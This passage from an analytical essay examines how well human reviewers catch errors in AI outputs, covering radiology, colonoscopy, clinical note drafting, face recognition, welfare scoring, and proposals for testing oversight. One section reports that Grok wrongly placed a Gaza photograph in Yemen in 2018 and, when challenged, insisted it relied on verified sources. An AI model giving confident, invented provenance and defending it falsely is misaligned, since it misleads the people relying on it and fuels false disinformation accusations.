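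The fracture study also suggests that such records can miss mistakes shared by radiologists and software. The 57 and 37 missed fractures, together with 19 false alarms by radiologists and 31 by the software, add up to 144, the total number of disagreements, so the study recorded no case in which both were wrong. Such cases probably occurred but were hard to find, because nothing prompts anyone to look again when the two agree.

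Breast screening programmes can count many of the cancers that everyone missed, because these come to light before the next appointment. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

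This is the best evidence here that people and software working together can do at least as well as people alone. It covers only their combined performance, so it does not show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught.

### Accepted text

The usual measure for drafted text is how much of the draft remains after human editing. Kang and Zhang (2026) report in *KnowBench* that clinicians kept 97.99% of the text in more than a million AI-drafted notes of medical visits. Both work for Knowtex, which makes the system. They state that accepted text is not necessarily correct, since a doctor can sign a note without noticing an error, and such an error raises the score.

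In a 500-word note, 2% is ten words, and deleting the "no" from "no chest pain", which reverses the meaning, changes only one. The problem is worse for omissions because the score does not count additions against the draft, so it stays the same when a doctor notices a missing allergy and types it in. Some of the accepted text may also be standard wording or unread material carried over from the last visit.

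Kang and Zhang say rubber-stamping can be detected by looking for high acceptance combined with almost no review time. They do not report review times, and they withhold the share of drafts that doctors signed and the measure of completeness.

The unit of measurement also makes a large difference. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, had nine radiologists rate both reports by MAIRA-X, a multimodal model, and the original reports on the same X-rays. The test was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the model's reports.

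| Share of reports or sentences | MAIRA-X | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that needed no correction | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Reports that needed no change | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |

A radiologist would have to change one report in five, without knowing in advance which ones, even though a vendor could accurately advertise that more than 97% of the sentences were acceptable.

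### Time saved in live use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI-drafted reports in routine care at a group of 12 hospitals. A multimodal model used the X-ray, an earlier image and basic clinical data to write a draft, which the radiologist could edit. The paper does not describe any heat map or written reason accompanying the draft. Across 11,980 X-rays, documentation took an average of 159.8 seconds with the drafts, compared with 189.2 seconds before.

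The radiologists edited the draft reports before signing them, typically making about 31 word changes per 100 words in chest reports and about 63 in reports on other parts of the body. Some of these changes will have been stylistic.

The AI drafts do not seem to have lowered the quality of reports. Colleagues who did not know which reports had started as AI drafts rated 800 reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports with drafts and 16 of the 11,980 without. The corrections are much weaker evidence than the ratings, because they include only errors that somebody found. In the MAIRA-X study, radiologists judged that 3.0% of their colleagues' ordinary reports had a critical error, more than 20 times the correction rate here.

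The wider evidence is poor. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none to have a low risk of bias. The effects on time were mixed. In one study of brain MRI, AI help cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but using AI to draft the report's conclusion increased editing time.

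A good AI draft may save no time if the doctor remains responsible for every word. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only 8.3% of the text and rated the quality as close to their own, but they did not report saving time. The paper calls this an accountability paradox, in which physicians must check even an accurate draft completely because they cannot delegate the responsibility. Three physicians are too few to establish a general pattern, but a shorter check would leave some of the draft unchecked.

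Comparing logs with patient outcomes can also reveal problems after launch. Sánchez cites a sepsis model in clinical use that scored 0.63 in an outside evaluation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The clinicians who used it had not noticed its poor performance, which is unsurprising because each saw only individual patients.

### Detection after the AI is switched off

Reviewers can catch a model's errors only if they can still do the task themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI erodes that ability. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video from the bowel, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without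 AI in the three months after.

The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study has become a standard reference for loss of skill, but its design can't show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme soon after the second period began, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers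 important. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

Another figure from the study suggests that the patients or the workload changed. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the only change had been that doctors lost skill and relied on the software, detection with the software should have fallen less.

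A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill in detecting polyps. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% afterwards, but that rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors.

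The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor might miss first. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing, which seems right. A hospital could test it locally by switching the software off on random days and recording inspection times.

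### A photograph from Gaza

Newsrooms publish far less about their checks than hospitals do. In one well-documented case from August 2025, readers used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to check a news photograph of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms. Grok wrongly said it showed a child in Yemen in 2018. A photographer for the news agency AFP had taken it in Gaza City on 2 August 2025, AFP reported. Critics accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation.

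Grok gave the people who asked a name, a country and a year, details that make an answer look researched. When challenged, it replied that it relied on verified sources. AFP could find the mistake without examining the pixels because it had the photographer, the date and the original file. Anyone else could have looked up the agency's caption.

This case is the reverse of the recycled flood picture, because the chatbot said a new picture was old. An editor who receives such an answer should ask for the older publication and treat the answer as unsupported if no link leads to it.

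### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. An analyst had used face recognition software to compare a still from the shop's security video with a state database of photographs. Williams's old driving licence photograph was ninth on the software's ranked list of candidates, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2024, but the analyst judged it the best match.

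The resulting report warned that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had not witnessed the theft but had watched the same video. The contractor picked Williams, and the police held him for about 30 hours.

Two people checked the software's suggestion and agreed with it, but neither added much independent evidence. The software had searched a huge database for faces resembling the one in the video, so anyone comparing its candidates with that video was likely to find a resemblance. The police did not establish where Williams had been at the time of the theft. Such software returns a ranking and similarity scores without reasons, but a heat map would hardly have helped, because the faces did look alike.

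In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Officers therefore need new information before making an arrest, and a more careful look at the same picture is not enough.

### Officials without reasons, and officials who resisted

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official had to review each high-risk application by hand but received no information about why the score was high. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

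The official saw a file that the system had labelled suspicious. Someone told to look for fraud will often find a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and under the strict rules of the time, a fault that small could cost a family the whole benefit. An explanation listing nationality as a factor would at least have exposed the discrimination, though the experiment with recruiters and bank staff suggests that many officials would still have followed the score.

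The record from Allegheny County is more encouraging. For a period, a technical fault caused the county's child welfare software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff had no explanation of the score, but they had the phone call and the family's records as separate evidence of the same risk.

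These offices seem to differ mainly in what the reviewer knew apart from the output. The Allegheny staff had independent information, while the Detroit contractor had only the video the software had used.

### Reviewer hours

A calculation shows how little time a hospital has for careful checking. Suppose the hospital handles 200 X-rays a day at the speeds Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues measured, and its drafts have critical errors as often as MAIRA-X's. These figures come from different hospitals and models, so the results are only a rough guide.

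| Arrangement | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|
| No drafts | 10.5 |
| AI drafts, one review each | 8.9 |
| AI drafts, plus a second unaided reading of one in ten X-rays | 9.9 |
| AI drafts, plus a second unaided reading of every X-ray | 19.4 |

The drafts save 98 minutes a day but contain about nine critical errors a day. If radiologists catch 60% of these, they miss between three and four. A second reading of one X-ray in ten would take nearly two thirds of the saved time. Even if the second reader never missed anything, it would find one of the remaining errors about every three days.

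This is less alarming than it sounds, because radiologists' own reports in the MAIRA-X study also had critical errors, at a rate of 3.0%, which would be six in 200 reports. To match ordinary practice, a reviewer would therefore have to catch only about 35% of the drafts' critical errors and add none. The danger is that managers will use the saved time to see more patients. The same staff could process about 237 X-rays in the original 10.5 hours, but the time for each check would depend on the drafts staying as good as in the trial.

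Some errors are so rare that reviewers can't stay alert for them. Huang and colleagues also tested whether their model could flag an unexpected collapsed lung that needed urgent attention, without showing radiologists the results. It missed nine of the 33 cases among 97,651 X-rays, or one per 10,850 X-rays. At that rate, a hospital with 200 X-rays a day would have a miss about every 54 days, and each of five radiologists sharing the work equally would encounter one about every 270 days.

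### Authority and blame

Staff in benefits offices and police forces face the same time pressure, often with less freedom to disagree. If a caseworker needs a supervisor's signature to override a score, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. The reviewer may also be the only person blamed when something goes wrong, because they signed the output, even though they didn't choose the software or set the caseload. Radiologists in two of the experiments felt similar pressure, which made them more willing to accept false alarms.

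In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Green cites evidence suggesting that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm.

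The Allegheny record shows that staff resisted some wrong scores, so the first criticism is too sweeping. But Green's proposal applies even if oversight sometimes works, because it only requires agencies to test oversight first. The Dutch tax authority could have done this by giving officials a set of files with known answers.

Even reviewers with full authority can use it unfairly. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score but may depart from it. When defendants had identical scores, the judges' use of this discretion followed racial patterns. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could check, so nobody could assess the individual decisions, and the pattern emerged only when researchers analysed many cases together.

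Lumbroso proposes that every consequential decision should come with a statement of the condition that would have reversed it. An official might write, "Refused because the payslip is above the limit; would approve if that job has ended." The applicant could then reply with the fact that matters, and an auditor could check whether the official treats other applicants the same way. Having to write the statement would also make it harder to sign an output without reading it. But if each statement took 30 seconds, a radiology department with 200 X-rays a day would spend 100 minutes writing them, slightly more than the drafts had saved.
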